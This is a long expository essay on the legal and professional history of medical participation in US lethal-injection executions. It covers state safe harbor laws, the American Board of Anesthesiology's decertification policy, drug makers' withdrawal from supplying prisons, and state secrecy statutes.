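Ty Alper published his survey of the 50 states later in 2009. He checked whether the statutes and regulations that define unprofessional conduct for doctors referred to the AMA's ethical standards. Ohio and Kentucky were the only death penalty states to cite the AMA's code in a statute. Maryland, Mississippi, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Tennessee did so in regulations.

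He concluded that a board that wanted to discipline a doctor for taking part had to clear three hurdles:

- it must have the power to punish breaches of the AMA's code;
- the state must have no safe harbor law;
- the state's death penalty law must not provide for doctors to take part.

Ohio's medical board cleared the first hurdle but not the third. It could suspend a doctor for violating the AMA's code, but only "to the extent permitted by law", and another Ohio law provided for prison physicians to attend executions. Alper doubted that any state's board could clear all three hurdles.

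The first hurdle is probably lower than Alper suggests. North Carolina is not among his seven states, because its law did not mention the AMA. Its board relied on a general clause that let it punish departures from prevailing medical practice "or the ethics of the medical profession". Alper thought such clauses would rarely help a board because doctors' presence was the prevailing practice at executions. But the word "or" let North Carolina's board rely on ethics alone, and it could look to the AMA for those ethics. The majority did not dispute this. The board lost because of the 1909 law, which is Alper's third hurdle.

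Kentucky's board may have had the best chance of disciplining a doctor who participated. O'Reilly (2010), in *Doctors who aid in executions unlikely to face sanctions*, reported that Kentucky and Illinois were the only death penalty states that specifically barred doctors from the execution chamber. Illinois had a safe harbor law and did not cite the AMA's code. Kentucky did cite the code, so its board could have punished a doctor without contradicting the death penalty law, unless a safe harbor law prevented it.

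Opponents of the death penalty kept appealing to medical boards, and in 2009 a group founded by Sister Helen Prejean, who wrote *Dead Man Walking*, began petitioning every state's board to declare it unethical for doctors to take part in executions. The group said openly that it wanted to make it "impossible for states to carry out their own protocols". This statement supported the suspicion, which California's lawyers had voiced in 2006, that opponents were using medical ethics to end executions. Zitrin, whose aims were more modest by then, told O'Reilly that he had never been very optimistic about the Georgia case but hoped further complaints might influence the public and legislators.

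O'Reilly reported that as of February 2010 no board had disciplined a doctor for taking part in an execution, and that the Federation of State Medical Boards knew of none considering a policy. Clinicians were still objecting in September 2026, when dozens in Tennessee told the governor that health workers should not help with executions by any method (Sweeney, 2026, *After failed execution, health workers say Tennessee's method flouts medical ethics*).

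### North Carolina's legislature goes further than the court

North Carolina legislators had tried to overrule the board themselves. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Execution/Physician Assistance Authorized* (2007) would have protected every health professional who helped with an execution, and two similar bills were pending when the Supreme Court ruled in 2009. The legislature passed such a law, *Capital Punishment/Amendments* (2013), in June 2013, with six Republican sponsors. Part of its stated purpose was "to codify the law" that stopped boards from punishing participants.

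The act did more than codify the 2009 ruling, which concerned only doctors and the medical board. The North Carolina General Statutes' *Health care professional assistance* (2013) uses almost the same words as Arkansas's law, and so protects nurses and pharmacists from their boards too. Brady had written that the medical board could still discipline a doctor who took part, but not "solely for participating", which seems to leave room to punish a doctor for doing the job badly. Under the 2013 act, no assistance of any kind is cause for discipline, so read literally it protects a nurse who mixes the wrong dose.

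The act also excludes executions from the practice of medicine. The North Carolina General Statutes' *Medicine and Allied Occupations* applies this exclusion to "any assistance whatsoever" with an execution. Hudson's dissent helps explain why the legislature didn't rely on this alone. The board could discipline doctors for conduct outside their practice, so only a direct ban on discipline would clearly end that power. In 2025 the legislature reworded the exclusion in the death penalty law to cover any method of execution, not just injection.

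Protecting doctors did not guarantee that one would attend, so in 2015 the legislature reduced the need for a doctor. WRAL (2015) reported that House Bill 774, the Restoring Proper Justice Act, passed the House by 84 votes to 33. The act took effect on 5 August. The North Carolina General Statutes' *Article 19. Execution* now lets a physician assistant, nurse practitioner, registered nurse, emergency medical technician or paramedic monitor the injection instead of a doctor. Brian Bechtol, a physician assistant who owned an urgent care clinic, told The Daily Tar Heel (*N.C. House bill would loosen execution restrictions*, 2015) that his profession was just as qualified for the work.

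If no doctor attends, one must still be on the premises to examine the body afterwards and pronounce the prisoner dead. This brings the doctor's job closer to what the AMA allows. If the nurse or paramedic who monitored the injection has already declared the death, the doctor might only be confirming it, which the AMA permits.

The 2015 act is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court majority's reasoning that the legislature must have wanted a doctor at executions for a doctor's special knowledge. Six years after that ruling, the legislature decided that an emergency medical technician would be enough. This does not prove Brady wrong about what the older law meant, since a different legislature passed it in 1909. But once doctors became difficult to find, legislators were willing to treat the requirement as an obstacle. Paul's legislative staff summary, *House Bill 774*, notes that the act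 also exempted executions from the state's rulemaking procedures. California's failure to follow such procedures had undone its revised protocol in 2008. The North Carolina bill also concealed the names of drug suppliers.

### Utah protects both choices

The Utah Legislature's *Physician Practice Amendments* (2026), also known as S.B. 80, provides that a physician does not commit unprofessional conduct by participating in an execution or by "refusing to participate" in one. The law took effect on 6 May 2026.

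This is neutral between doctors who disagree about executions, and it is fairer to those who refuse than Arkansas's or North Carolina's law, which protects only those who help. The clause on refusing may also have some practical value. Stephens had read North Carolina's old law as giving the prison's doctor a duty at executions, and a board that read a law that way might treat refusal as misconduct.

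But before S.B. 80, doctors who refused and doctors who participated did not face equal risks. A doctor who refuses is doing what the AMA's code requires, so a medical board has little reason to object. The known penalties for refusing came from employers, as Ron Shansky found in Illinois and Kim Thorburn in California. S.B. 80 does not stop a prison from penalizing a doctor who refuses, because it changes only the definition of unprofessional conduct, which governs a doctor's licence. Its clause on participating removes a more realistic threat, since a board that followed the AMA would punish a doctor who helped.

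The law also favors the state over the medical profession. The AMA wants one rule for all doctors, and a board that could enforce it might leave the state with no doctor for its executions, as nearly happened in North Carolina. When each doctor is free to choose, the state only has to find one who is willing. A legislature that wanted executions to continue could therefore vote for S.B. 80 without giving up much. Legislators might also support it because they sincerely believe that a question on which doctors differ so much should be left to each doctor's conscience.

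Utah's protection for participants is narrower than Arkansas's. It covers only physicians, not the nurses and pharmacists whom Arkansas and North Carolina protect. It also applies only to a doctor who acts "in accordance with state law and Department of Corrections protocol", so the board could still discipline a doctor who departs from the protocol. Utah's protection for doctors who refuse to participate has no such condition.

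## 2010 onwards: the anesthesiology board threatens certification

By 2010 courts and legislatures had left state medical boards with almost no power over doctors who took part in executions. On 15 February that year the American Board of Anesthesiology (ABA), the private body that certifies anaesthesiologists, made helping with a lethal injection grounds for losing its certificate, which most hospitals require. Stein reported in the Washington Post story *Doctors’ association draws line on lethal injections* that no other organisation had threatened a health worker with so harsh a penalty for taking part in an execution.

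### What the policy threatens

The American Board of Anesthesiology used the American Medical Association's (AMA) definition of participation instead of writing its own. It incorporated the June 2000 version of the AMA's opinion on capital punishment into its professional standing policy, which sets the conditions certified doctors must keep meeting after passing the exams. *Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment* (2014), the board's commentary on the policy, refers doctors to the AMA for what counts as participation. Everything on the AMA's list of such actions therefore applies, so an anesthesiologist could lose certification just for giving technical advice.

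The ABA's rule is narrower than the AMA's in one respect, because it covers only lethal injection. An anaesthesiologist who helped with an electrocution would not break it, although the ABA could still apply its general requirement of professionalism.

The ABA takes no side on the death penalty. It shares the AMA's reasons for opposing participation and has another specific to anaesthesiology, that a lethal injection looks like the start of an operation. Mark Rockoff, the board's secretary in 2010, pointed out that patients are already nervous about medical procedures, and the board feared that they would come to distrust their anaesthesiologists. This is plausible, but the ABA offered no evidence for it, and the California court that considered patients' trust in doctors generally had found none in 1998.

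Under the American Board of Anesthesiology (ABA) policy, as printed in its 2013 booklet of information, certificates "may be revoked" if the board determines that a doctor took part in an execution. Much of the press described the penalty as automatic. Stein wrote that the ABA had "decided to revoke" the certificate of any member who took part, and the Death Penalty Information Center reported that it "will revoke" them. In its original notice, quoted in First Things (2010), the ABA told anaesthesiologists that they "may not participate in capital punishment if they wish to be certified", which lent some support to that reading. The 2014 commentary omits this sentence. The ABA's 2025–26 Policy Book also allows for suspension, a milder penalty.

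The AMA's definition of participation is so wide that, if revocation were automatic, a doctor who answered a warden's question about a dose would lose certification just as one who injected the drugs would. Because the ABA "may" revoke certification but doesn't have to, it can treat the two differently or do nothing to either, and a doctor who is thinking of helping can't know in advance which it will do.

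### Why state laws do not stop it

North Carolina's medical board lost in 2009 partly because the legislature had created it and could overrule it. The American Board of Anesthesiology (ABA), which has certified anaesthesiologists since 1938, is a nonprofit that no legislature created. Alper's three hurdles don't apply to it either, because they all concern what state law allows a licensing board to do.

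Safe harbor laws also tend not to cover board certification. Missouri's law, in FindLaw's *Missouri Revised Statutes Title XXXVII. Criminal Procedure § 546.720*, forbids a "licensing board or department" from taking disciplinary action against "the person's license" because of a lawful execution, but the ABA does not issue licences. Stephen Smith, then president of the Missouri Society of Anesthesiologists, nevertheless told Missourinet (2010) that under state law no agency could take any action against the execution team. On the wording of the statute, he was wrong about private certifiers. He was more accurate when he added that the state would keep the team's names secret.

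The ABA's threat has force because physicians depend on certification. According to Waisel's *Disagreements between Medical Specialty Boards and their Diplomates* (2015), more than 75 per cent of American physicians are certified by a specialty board, and many of the rest are near the end of their careers or just starting. A critic of the system, quoted in Becker's *The real 'gatekeeper' in medicine*, complains that employment contracts, hospital bylaws and insurance networks have come to require certification.

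A doctor whose certificate is revoked has little recourse. The ABA gives the doctor notice and a chance to respond in writing, but it alone judges the evidence. Under its current rules, it will reconsider a revocation for poor professional standing only if the doctor can document that a medical licence "has been restored without restrictions". A doctor who lost a certificate over an execution would probably have had a clean licence all along, and so would have no restoration to document.

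### The anaesthesiologist known as M3

In 2006 Missouri wrote to 298 anaesthesiologists and found none willing to help. By 2013 its execution team included a board-certified anaesthesiologist, identified in court papers as M3.

On 29 August 2013 the American Civil Liberties Union of Eastern Missouri asked the ABA to suspend M3's certificate before two executions due that autumn. According to the ACLU of Missouri's *Letter to American Board of Anesthesiology* (2013), M3 had already taken part in at least one execution. Missouri had disclosed that its doctor held ABA certification. But the corrections department, citing the state's secrecy statute, would not give the doctor's name, gender or home town, the News Tribune reported. An ABA spokeswoman then said that the board could not act without a name, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctors assist in executions despite ethics rules* (2014).

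The ABA is unlikely to discover such a name itself. Its Policy Book describes it as "not an investigative body", and it relies on medical boards, the police and the courts for information. The ABA's *Mission Critical* (2026) reports that its committee considers about 60 professional standing cases a year. Most start when the Federation of State Medical Boards' notification system reports a restriction on a doctor's licence. If a safe harbor law bars a medical board from disciplining a doctor for an execution, the board has no restriction to report. These laws therefore protect anaesthesiologists from the ABA indirectly, by cutting off its usual source of cases.

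Rockoff told Stein in 2010 that the ABA had not disciplined anyone under the policy. As of December 2026, there is no public report that it has revoked a certificate because of an execution. A revocation might have gone unnoticed, however. The ABA posts final actions on its website, but when someone asks about a revoked certificate, its standard reply gives the dates and no reason.

### Evidence that the threat deterred doctors

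Most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources. Stein spoke to several anaesthesiologists, some of whom had advised prisons or testified in lawsuits over executions, and they described a chilling effect. One, who had advised prison officials in his state about doses, said, "It sure will deter me." The doctors who criticised the policy thought the decision should be left to each doctor's conscience, and refused to be named because they feared repercussions.

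These statements are weak evidence of what doctors went on to do. The doctors made them within three months of the policy, and they opposed it, so they had a reason to emphasise its drawbacks. But their insistence on anonymity is some sign that they took the threat seriously.

Mark Dershwitz's withdrawal in 2014 is better documented. He was the anaesthesiologist who had defended California's protocol in the Morales case, and by then he had given expert opinions for 22 states and the federal government. Judges in Florida, Ohio and Oklahoma had relied on him when approving execution methods. That June he told the states he was stopping this work, according to Welsh-Huggins's Associated Press story *States' leading lethal injection expert ends role*.

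Dershwitz blamed his decision to quit on a press release from Ohio's corrections department. In January the state had executed Dennis McGuire with a new combination of two drugs, which Dershwitz had supported in court, and the execution took 26 minutes. On 28 April the department announced that its lawyers had "discussed the events and observations" of the execution with Dershwitz and that it was raising the doses. A reader could easily conclude that he had advised on the increase, which would have been participation under the ABA's policy. Dershwitz replied that the state had only told him what happened, and Ohio confirmed in a letter two days later that he had played no part in the decision. He still quit. He wrote that it was too early to know whether he would face any permanent action, and that he could not take the chance of the same mistake happening again when there was no proper review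 of what states published.

Dershwitz may have had other reasons to stop, since McGuire's execution had brought a lawsuit and a lot of criticism. But he still defended the drugs and his testimony. He announced his decision a month before Arizona's nearly two-hour execution with the same combination in July, so that execution can't explain it.

The ABA bars its members from helping states develop protocols but lets them serve as expert witnesses, which was Dershwitz's main work, PublicSource reported. The rule still led him to give up that work, because a careless state could make it look like something the board prohibited.

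His departure left at least one state with no doctor to defend its procedures in court, according to a Guardian report summarised by Fordham Law News (2014). In the report, Deborah Denno predicted that states would be "scrambling" for experts just as they were for drugs. Mark Heath, a Columbia University anaesthesiologist who often testified for prisoners, doubted that any other expert would support Ohio's drug combination, as much because of the drugs themselves as because of the ABA.

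M3 and Dershwitz were both anaesthesiologists working for states under the same policy. M3's involvement was more serious by the AMA's standards, but M3 was safe because nobody outside the state knew M3's identity. Dershwitz, who had testified under his own name, stopped testifying. Two doctors are too few to establish a pattern, but the contrast is consistent with how the ABA gets its information. Its threat falls mainly on doctors who act openly, so a state can remove most of the risk to its execution team by hiding the members' names.

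### Should a certifying body do this?

In *Rethinking the Ethics of Physician Participation in Lethal Injection Execution*, Nelson and Ashby (2011) accepted that there were good arguments against taking part, but they objected to the penalty. They thought doctors should decide for themselves whether to take part, and that professional bodies "should not flatly destroy the careers of those who do." Lawrence Nelson taught philosophy at Santa Clara University, and Brandon Ashby was a graduate student at Oxford.

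Nelson and Ashby did not object to the AMA expelling a member for taking part in an execution, according to *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned* (2011), a summary by the Hastings Center, which published their article. But a doctor who loses certification, unlike one who is expelled, can lose both patients and a job. They thought this too harsh for conduct that nearly every death penalty state allowed or required, and that might spare a prisoner pain. They argued that the record of botched executions was among the best reasons for having a doctor present. They concluded that taking part did not fully serve medicine's ideals but was not "strictly anathema to them" either.

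They also suggested that death penalty states could forbid professional bodies to punish doctors who take part in executions, as Oregon and Washington do for doctors who help terminally ill patients die under those states' laws. The First Things article argued that such laws violate the freedom of private associations to choose their members. It defended the ABA's right to expel people but accused the board of hypocrisy for not also punishing doctors who assist suicides.

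The ABA could answer Nelson and Ashby that certification is voluntary and has always required more than a licence does. This is formally true, but the ABA can't rely on it very heavily, because its threat would deter no one if anaesthesiologists could easily do without the certificate.

Waisel, who in 2007 had defended doctors' freedom to take part in executions, was more concerned about the precedent. Certifying bodies had typically revoked certificates over felonies or lost licences, and he called punishing a legal act to protect a specialty's reputation "a sea change". He compared the ABA's policy with a ruling by the gynaecologists' board, which had told its members to stop treating men at high risk of anal cancer. That board reversed itself after doctors and patients protested. The ABA's policy drew no similar protest, perhaps because it affected far fewer doctors. Waisel allowed that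 the policy might be reasonable, given how closely lethal injection resembles anaesthesia, but he wanted public discussion and evidence of harm before any board banned something legal.

The main defence of decertification was *Physicians, Medical Ethics, and Execution by Lethal Injection* (Truog, Cohen and Rockoff, May 2014). Rockoff, the ABA's former secretary, had helped to introduce the policy. The paper responded to a report by a committee of lawyers at the Constitution Project, a legal policy group. The committee had recommended that medical personnel supervise every medical part of an execution, even if their professional bodies forbade it.

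Truog and colleagues replied that governments have often used medicine's skills and standing for their own purposes. They gave the example of doctors at torture interrogations, who know how to cause the most pain with the least risk of lasting injury. In his BioEdge summary of the article, *Should doctors take part in executions?*, Michael Cook reports that they thought it cynical to build a system on the expectation that some doctors would break their profession's rules. According to the Los Angeles Times, they wanted medical boards to revoke the certification of such doctors.

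This answers Nelson and Ashby only in part. If killing a prisoner can never be a proper use of medical skill, reducing the prisoner's suffering doesn't justify the doctor's participation. But that doesn't mean the doctor should lose their livelihood. The better argument for a heavy penalty is practical. Truog and colleagues described the profession's support for the rule as practically uniform, but Farber's surveys had shown that this was true only of its associations, not of its members. When so many doctors disagree with a rule, a state can count on finding one who will break it unless doctors are penalized for doing so.

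### Other boards and other specialists

The ABA is one of 24 specialty boards in the American Board of Medical Specialties. Amnesty International USA's *Medical Ethics and Executions* (2010) raised the question of whether other professions would follow the ABA's example, and the Hastings Center thought other boards might. As of December 2026, none is known to have done so.

Other boards have made the same threat for other reasons. During the COVID-19 pandemic, specialty boards warned doctors that they could lose their certification for spreading false information, particularly about vaccines, according to Medical Staff Briefing. The American Board of Emergency Medicine issued one of these warnings. Emergency physicians are an obvious choice for an execution team because they are used to difficult veins, and Carlo Musso was one. An equivalent rule from their board might have limited states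 more than the ABA's did.

There is little sign that the ABA's policy drove states to use doctors from other specialties. They had already been doing so for decades, as with Gawande's Dr. A and Dr. B and with Alan Doerhoff, who assisted at more than 50 executions in Missouri. After the policy, Ohio used a coroner and a medical team to execute McGuire, the Los Angeles Times reported. Missouri, by contrast, replaced its surgeon with an anaesthesiologist.

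Amnesty had predicted in 2010 that the policy would have little effect on executions, because any state still using anaesthesiologists could stop using them or change its protocol. Few states had ever used one, and the Supreme Court had ruled in *Baze* that they did not need to.

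## 2010 to 2018: drug makers refuse and states hide suppliers and executioners

States that executed prisoners without an anaesthesiologist still needed an anaesthetic. In 2010, 34 of the 35 states that used lethal injection relied on sodium thiopental, and Hospira was the only American company that made it, according to Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011). When Hospira stopped making it and other drug makers barred sales to prisons, states bought drugs abroad, tried new ones and turned to small pharmacies. They also hid the names of the people and firms that helped them.

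### The makers withdraw

Production problems at Hospira in 2009 caused a shortage of sodium thiopental that delayed executions. The company planned to resume production at a factory in Liscate, Italy, but the Italian authorities wanted a guarantee that no prison would use the drug in executions. Hospira could not control where wholesalers' stock ended up, and in January 2011 it abandoned the drug, which also ended its supply to hospitals. According to Bioscience Technology's *US company stops making key death penalty drug* (2011), a spokesman said the company would not risk liability in Italy. Its stated reason was legal, unlike the ethical objections of the doctors who withdrew from Michael Morales's execution in 2006.

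Other European governments applied similar pressure. Germany's health minister asked German firms not to supply thiopental for executions, Chemistry World reported. Britain banned exports of thiopental to the United States, then added three more execution drugs to the ban in 2011. That December, the European Union began requiring exporters to get permission before shipping barbiturate anaesthetics that could be used in executions.

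Many states switched to pentobarbital, another barbiturate, which the Danish company Lundbeck sold in the United States as Nembutal. Lundbeck wrote to prisons in 11 states demanding that they stop using it in executions, and none replied, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Sole Provider of New Drug for U.S. Executions Faces Ethical Dilemma* (2025). At first the company thought it had no legal means of stopping them, but in July 2011 it began selling Nembutal only through a specialty pharmacy that shipped directly to buyers. The Hindu reported that each buyer had to sign a form promising not to make the drug available for executions. This let Lundbeck refuse prisons without withdrawing a drug that patients needed.

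Other companies adopted similar controls, and Pfizer announced a ban in May 2016. According to Konrad's *Behind the Curtain* (2018), a study for the Death Penalty Information Center, more than fifty manufacturers had acted by August 2018 to keep their drugs out of executions. They included every federally approved supplier of the drugs that prisons had traditionally used.

In March 2015, the American Pharmacists Association and the International Academy of Compounding Pharmacists discouraged their members from taking part in executions. Their wording was softer than that of the American Medical Association (AMA), which said doctors "must not" take part. Like the AMA, they had no power over anyone's licence.

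A drug maker's refusal can hinder executions more than a doctor's, because when a drug's only maker stops supplying it, every state loses that source at once. Gibson and Lain (2015) argued in *Death Penalty Drugs* that Europe's opposition to the death penalty had affected American executions through a "moral marketplace", even though American courts gave it little weight.

### Imports, new drugs and small pharmacies

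States first responded by buying thiopental abroad. Georgia told Arkansas about a London wholesaler called Dream Pharma, and Arkansas told Arizona. The law professor Corinna Barrett Lain said in an interview (Rawles, 2025, *Secrets of the Killing State Exposes Realities of Lethal Injection*) that the firm consisted of a desk and two filing cabinets in the back of a driving school. Arizona bought the drug even though a pharmacist advising the state doubted that the firm was reputable and thought the drug probably lacked federal approval.

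Days before Arizona was due to execute Jeffrey Landrigan in October 2010, his lawyers learned that the drug for his execution came from abroad. A federal judge ordered the state to disclose the source, and it refused. The U.S. Supreme Court let the execution go ahead because Landrigan had offered only speculation that the drug was unsafe. His lawyers learned after the execution that the supplier was Dream Pharma.

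In 2011 the Drug Enforcement Administration seized imported thiopental from five states, and a federal appeals court later ruled that such imports were illegal. Some states kept trying to import the drug. Kayem, an Indian company, had sold it to Nebraska and Louisiana for $2 a vial. Its owner did not want to be an accessory to executions, so when South Dakota approached him, he raised the price to $20 a vial, hoping to deter the state. South Dakota bought 500 vials anyway, but federal rules kept it from using them.

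Chris Harris, who had worked for Kayem and had no pharmaceutical training, was more willing to supply states. According to Konrad, he obtained free samples from a Swiss company by saying he wanted to register the drug in Zambia, then sold them to Nebraska for $5,400. In 2015 Nebraska paid him another $54,000 for drugs that never left India, because FedEx would not deliver them without import papers. Federal officials stopped shipments to Arizona and Texas at the airport.

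States also changed drugs. Oklahoma used pentobarbital in December 2010, and by 2018 states had used eight drugs that were new to executions, including the sedative midazolam and the opioid fentanyl. Missouri planned to use propofol, the most common anaesthetic in hospitals. Its German maker, Fresenius Kabi, warned that the European Union would respond by restricting exports, which would put millions of patients at risk. Missouri's governor called off the execution and told the corrections department to find another drug. The warning worked because export restrictions would have endangered hospital patients, whereas Lundbeck had not threatened any consequences in its letters.

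As drug makers tightened their controls, some officials hid what the drugs were for. In 2011, an Ohio official told a colleague in writing, "Do not mention anything about corrections in the phone call", and advised them to say they worked for the mental health department. Louisiana told a hospital pharmacy that it needed a drug for a "medical patient". In Nevada in 2018, the prison pharmacy director knew that the manufacturer Alvogen objected to executions. She offered to order more midazolam before the press found out, because she was sure the company would cut her off after that. A judge found that the state had acted in bad faith and barred it from using the drug.

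Compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order for patients who can't take a mass-produced version, were the most durable replacement for the drug makers. The Food and Drug Administration does not check the safety or effectiveness of compounded drugs, and their quality varies. Missouri bought pentobarbital from the Apothecary Shoppe in Tulsa, Oklahoma, which had no licence to sell in Missouri. An official drove there with $11,000 in cash and brought the drug back. Inspectors later found 1,892 violations of Oklahoma's guidelines at the pharmacy.

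Journalists identified the Apothecary Shoppe as Missouri's supplier in January 2014. Michael Taylor, whose challenge had stopped the state's executions in 2006, sued the pharmacy in February. BuzzFeed News' *FBI Documents Don’t Back Up Claimed Threat To Execution Drug Supplier* reported that it settled within weeks by agreeing not to sell execution drugs to the state. Missouri switched to another pharmacy, Foundation Care, which the FDA had labelled "high risk", and executed Taylor that month. The public didn't learn the new supplier's name until 2018, after Missouri had used its drugs in 17 executions.

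### Missouri's law, clause by clause

Missouri's secrecy law was older than the drug shortage. Prisoners' lawyers had exposed the record of Alan Doerhoff, the surgeon who mixed the state's execution drugs. He had been sued for malpractice more than twenty times, and two hospitals had barred him from practising. A federal judge banned him from Missouri's executions, and in 2007 the legislature responded by passing the law, which made it much harder to investigate his successors.

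The Missouri General Assembly's *House Bill No. 820* (2007) rewrote section 546.720 of the state's statutes. It requires the corrections director to choose an execution team of people who give the drugs and those, "such as medical personnel", who directly support them. The bill makes their identities confidential and closes any part of a record that could identify a current or former member to public records requests. It also exempts those records from "discovery, subpoena, or other means of legal compulsion", so a prisoner cannot get a name through a lawsuit. Only the part of the protocol about giving the drugs stays public.

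The subsection's confidentiality covers members of the execution team "as defined in the execution protocol", which the corrections department writes. This let the department add its drug suppliers to the team in 2013 without a vote in the legislature. A trial judge ordered the department to name its pharmacists, but an appeals court reversed that order in 2017. KCUR (2017) reported that the court relied on the director's discretion to choose the team and on the statute's reference to "direct support".

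The third subsection bars anyone from knowingly revealing a member's identity without the director's approval. The person exposed can sue for damages, including punitive damages if the disclosure was wilful. An earlier version in the Missouri House of Representatives would have made disclosure a crime.

The last subsection contains the state's safe harbor law. It also makes the state's legal expense fund available to team members if someone sues over their official work.

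The second and third subsections protect a doctor from organizations that the safe harbor law does not restrain, such as the American Board of Anesthesiology. The board cannot subpoena the name of M3, the anesthesiologist on Missouri's team, and a nurse or guard who reported a colleague to it could have to pay damages. The same provisions keep a hospital from learning that one of its doctors assists at executions, and they keep the AMA from learning which members to expel.

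Secrecy about suppliers similarly keeps drug makers from enforcing their contracts. Akorn, another manufacturer, barred sales to prisons in 2015, but it could act against a distributor that broke this rule only if it knew about the sale. The public learned in 2017 that Missouri had Akorn's pentobarbital, after somebody misfiled a sealed court transcript. That year, Arkansas told a court that it needed secrecy to stop companies from suing over their drugs and imposing "even more distribution controls".

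A company that knew about a sale could not always stop an execution. The distributor McKesson learned within days that Arkansas had bought a Pfizer paralytic for executions in 2017. It sued to get the drug back, but Arkansas kept it and executed four men.

### Georgia's "confidential state secret"

By 2013 states were mainly worried about losing their execution drugs, and Georgia's secrecy act reflects this. Governor Nathan Deal signed the two-part act, House Bill 122, that May, according to JURIST's *Georgia Supreme Court to rule on challenge to execution drug secrecy law* (2014), and it took effect on 1 July.

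Georgia's law defines "identifying information" as a person's or firm's name, address, telephone number, day and month of birth, social security number or professional qualifications. Because qualifications are secret, a prisoner there may not learn whether the person looking for a vein is a surgeon or someone who has never done it before. Missouri's law keeps secret only information that could identify someone, so the state could disclose that its doctor held a certificate in anaesthesiology.

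The second part covers anyone who takes part in an execution and anyone who "manufactures, supplies, compounds, or prescribes" the drugs or equipment. It includes suppliers from the start, whereas Missouri had to add them through its protocol. Compounding pharmacies work from prescriptions, so the word "prescribes" means the act also hides doctors who write them for executions, which the AMA defines as participation. The act classifies all this information as a "confidential state secret" and exempts it from both the state's open records law and "judicial process".

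Two days after the act took effect, a court set a new execution date for Warren Hill, who had beaten a fellow prisoner to death. The state told Hill that a compounding pharmacy had made his pentobarbital but would not name the pharmacy. It gave him a laboratory test report with the laboratory's name and other parts blacked out. A trial judge blocked the use of the drug while Hill challenged the act.

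Georgia's Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to two in May 2014. Hines (2014), in *Owens et al. v. Hill*, wrote for the majority that all of Hill's claims required him to show a substantial risk of serious harm, the standard set in *Baze v. Rees*. Hill's expert had cited a federal survey that found contamination in about a third of the sterile products from certain compounding pharmacies. Hines answered that contamination was irrelevant, because a prisoner would be unconscious almost at once and dead before an infection could develop. The expert had also warned of weak doses and solid particles in the drug, but could not say how likely these were. Hines added that Hill had not explained how the pharmacy's name would strengthen his case.

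Hines addressed the public's right to know by pointing out that executioners had traditionally worn hoods. He thought the same reasons for privacy applied to suppliers, who might otherwise refuse to help. He left open an exception for a prisoner whose case was strong except for the hidden information. Even then, a court might give the prisoner a sample of the drug to test instead of the supplier's name.

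Justice Robert Benham dissented, joined by Justice Carol Hunstein. Benham agreed that speculation could not prove a punishment cruel, but said Hill was speculating only because the state would not tell him anything. He argued that it was unfair to reject a claim for lack of evidence that the state was withholding. He dismissed the state's assurances about the drug as "hollow invocations of 'trust us'". He would have given Hill the names of the pharmacy and its suppliers, with safeguards to protect the people involved.

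Hines was right that sterility hardly matters to someone who will be dead within minutes. Benham's argument about proof is stronger, because the opening Hines left helps only a prisoner who already has most of a case, and such a case would often begin with a pharmacy's inspection record. For example, once reporters had identified the Apothecary Shoppe and Foundation Care as Missouri's suppliers, they could look up both pharmacies' violations.

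Less than a year later, on 2 March 2015, Georgia called off Kelly Gissendaner's execution because her pentobarbital was cloudy. The state's expert said the pharmacy might have prepared it wrongly, while officials suggested the drug had got too cold. Hines had correctly predicted that somebody would notice particles before injecting the drug. The state promised to publish a study of what had gone wrong but never did.

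### How far the secrecy went

Konrad counted 13 states that passed new secrecy statutes between January 2011 and August 2018. At least eight more relied on older laws, regulations or policies. The statutes differed mainly in how much disclosure a court could allow. Arkansas and Virginia allowed some disclosure in a lawsuit, but Wyoming's law barred anyone from authorising or ordering it. South Dakota made disclosure a crime, with up to a year in prison.

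Seventeen states carried out 246 lethal injections in that period. All 17 withheld some information about the process, and 16 withheld the source of the drugs. Fourteen did not guarantee that witnesses could see the whole execution, and 15 did not guarantee that they could hear it. None guaranteed that witnesses would know when staff gave each drug, so a witness who sees a prisoner lying still can't tell whether the anaesthetic has worked or the paralytic has taken effect. These counts come from the Death Penalty Information Center, which is critical of how states carry out executions, but they rest on published laws and procedures that anyone can check.

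*Secrets of the Killing State* (Lain, 2025) examines in more detail what states were hiding. Lain, a former prosecutor who teaches at the University of Richmond, wanted to know why states were so bad at lethal injection when vets managed it routinely. She drew on court files, public records and the work of investigative reporters. The book also describes earlier attempts to get around clinicians who refused. For example, officials at one state prison turned to Fred Leuchter for his injection machine because the prison's doctors would not take part.

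In *Author Corinna Barrett Lain on the Untold Story of Lethal Injection*, an interview with Holsinger, Lain described execution team members whose histories had emerged only through lawsuits. One was a former nurse whose licence had been revoked. Another was on probation after felony charges and needed permission to leave the state to work on a federal execution. These cases show that secrecy can conceal unfit staff, but the secrecy laws make it almost impossible to find out how common such staff are.

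Lain also describes informal concealment. When Nebraska executed a man with fentanyl in 2018, witnesses saw him turn purple, and then officials closed the curtain for 14 minutes. The officials later said they had always planned to close it then. Texas stopped performing autopsies on executed prisoners after scientists began studying the results, and a prison official explained that the state already knew how the prisoners had died.

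In Oklahoma, officials hid information even from each other. In January 2015 the state executed Charles Warner with the wrong drug, and that September it nearly did the same to Richard Glossip. A grand jury found that no one had put the drug order in writing because of worries about confidentiality. The pharmacist did not receive the protocol until after ordering the drugs. The person responsible for checking the execution team's credentials could not do so because the members' names were withheld. The jurors blamed a "paranoia of identifying participants" that had led administrators to break their own rules.

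### Threats and boycotts

States say they keep executioners and suppliers secret because they might face violence, and because protests, boycotts and lawsuits would drive them away. Both reasons draw on a reasonable argument about democracy, that if voters and courts have approved a sentence, opponents who could not change the law should not be able to block it by frightening pharmacists.

The evidence for violence is weak. The states' main example was a 2014 message to the Apothecary Shoppe from Nick Humez, a retired humanities professor. He questioned whether making execution drugs was prudent and advised the pharmacy to improve its security, because "it only takes one fanatic with a truckload of fertilizer". This referred to the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, and a pharmacist in Tulsa could well have found it menacing. But Humez had given his real name and telephone number, and said he meant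 it as a warning to be careful.

Texas and Ohio hired a security consultant, Lawrence Cunningham, who testified that the FBI had taken the message seriously enough to investigate. BuzzFeed News obtained the FBI's report, which showed that its Tulsa office first heard of threats months later, from a reporter. An employee then told police about a couple of threatening but vague calls and emails. The pharmacy never sent the FBI copies of the emails. Cunningham had not spoken to any supplier and knew of no attack on one.

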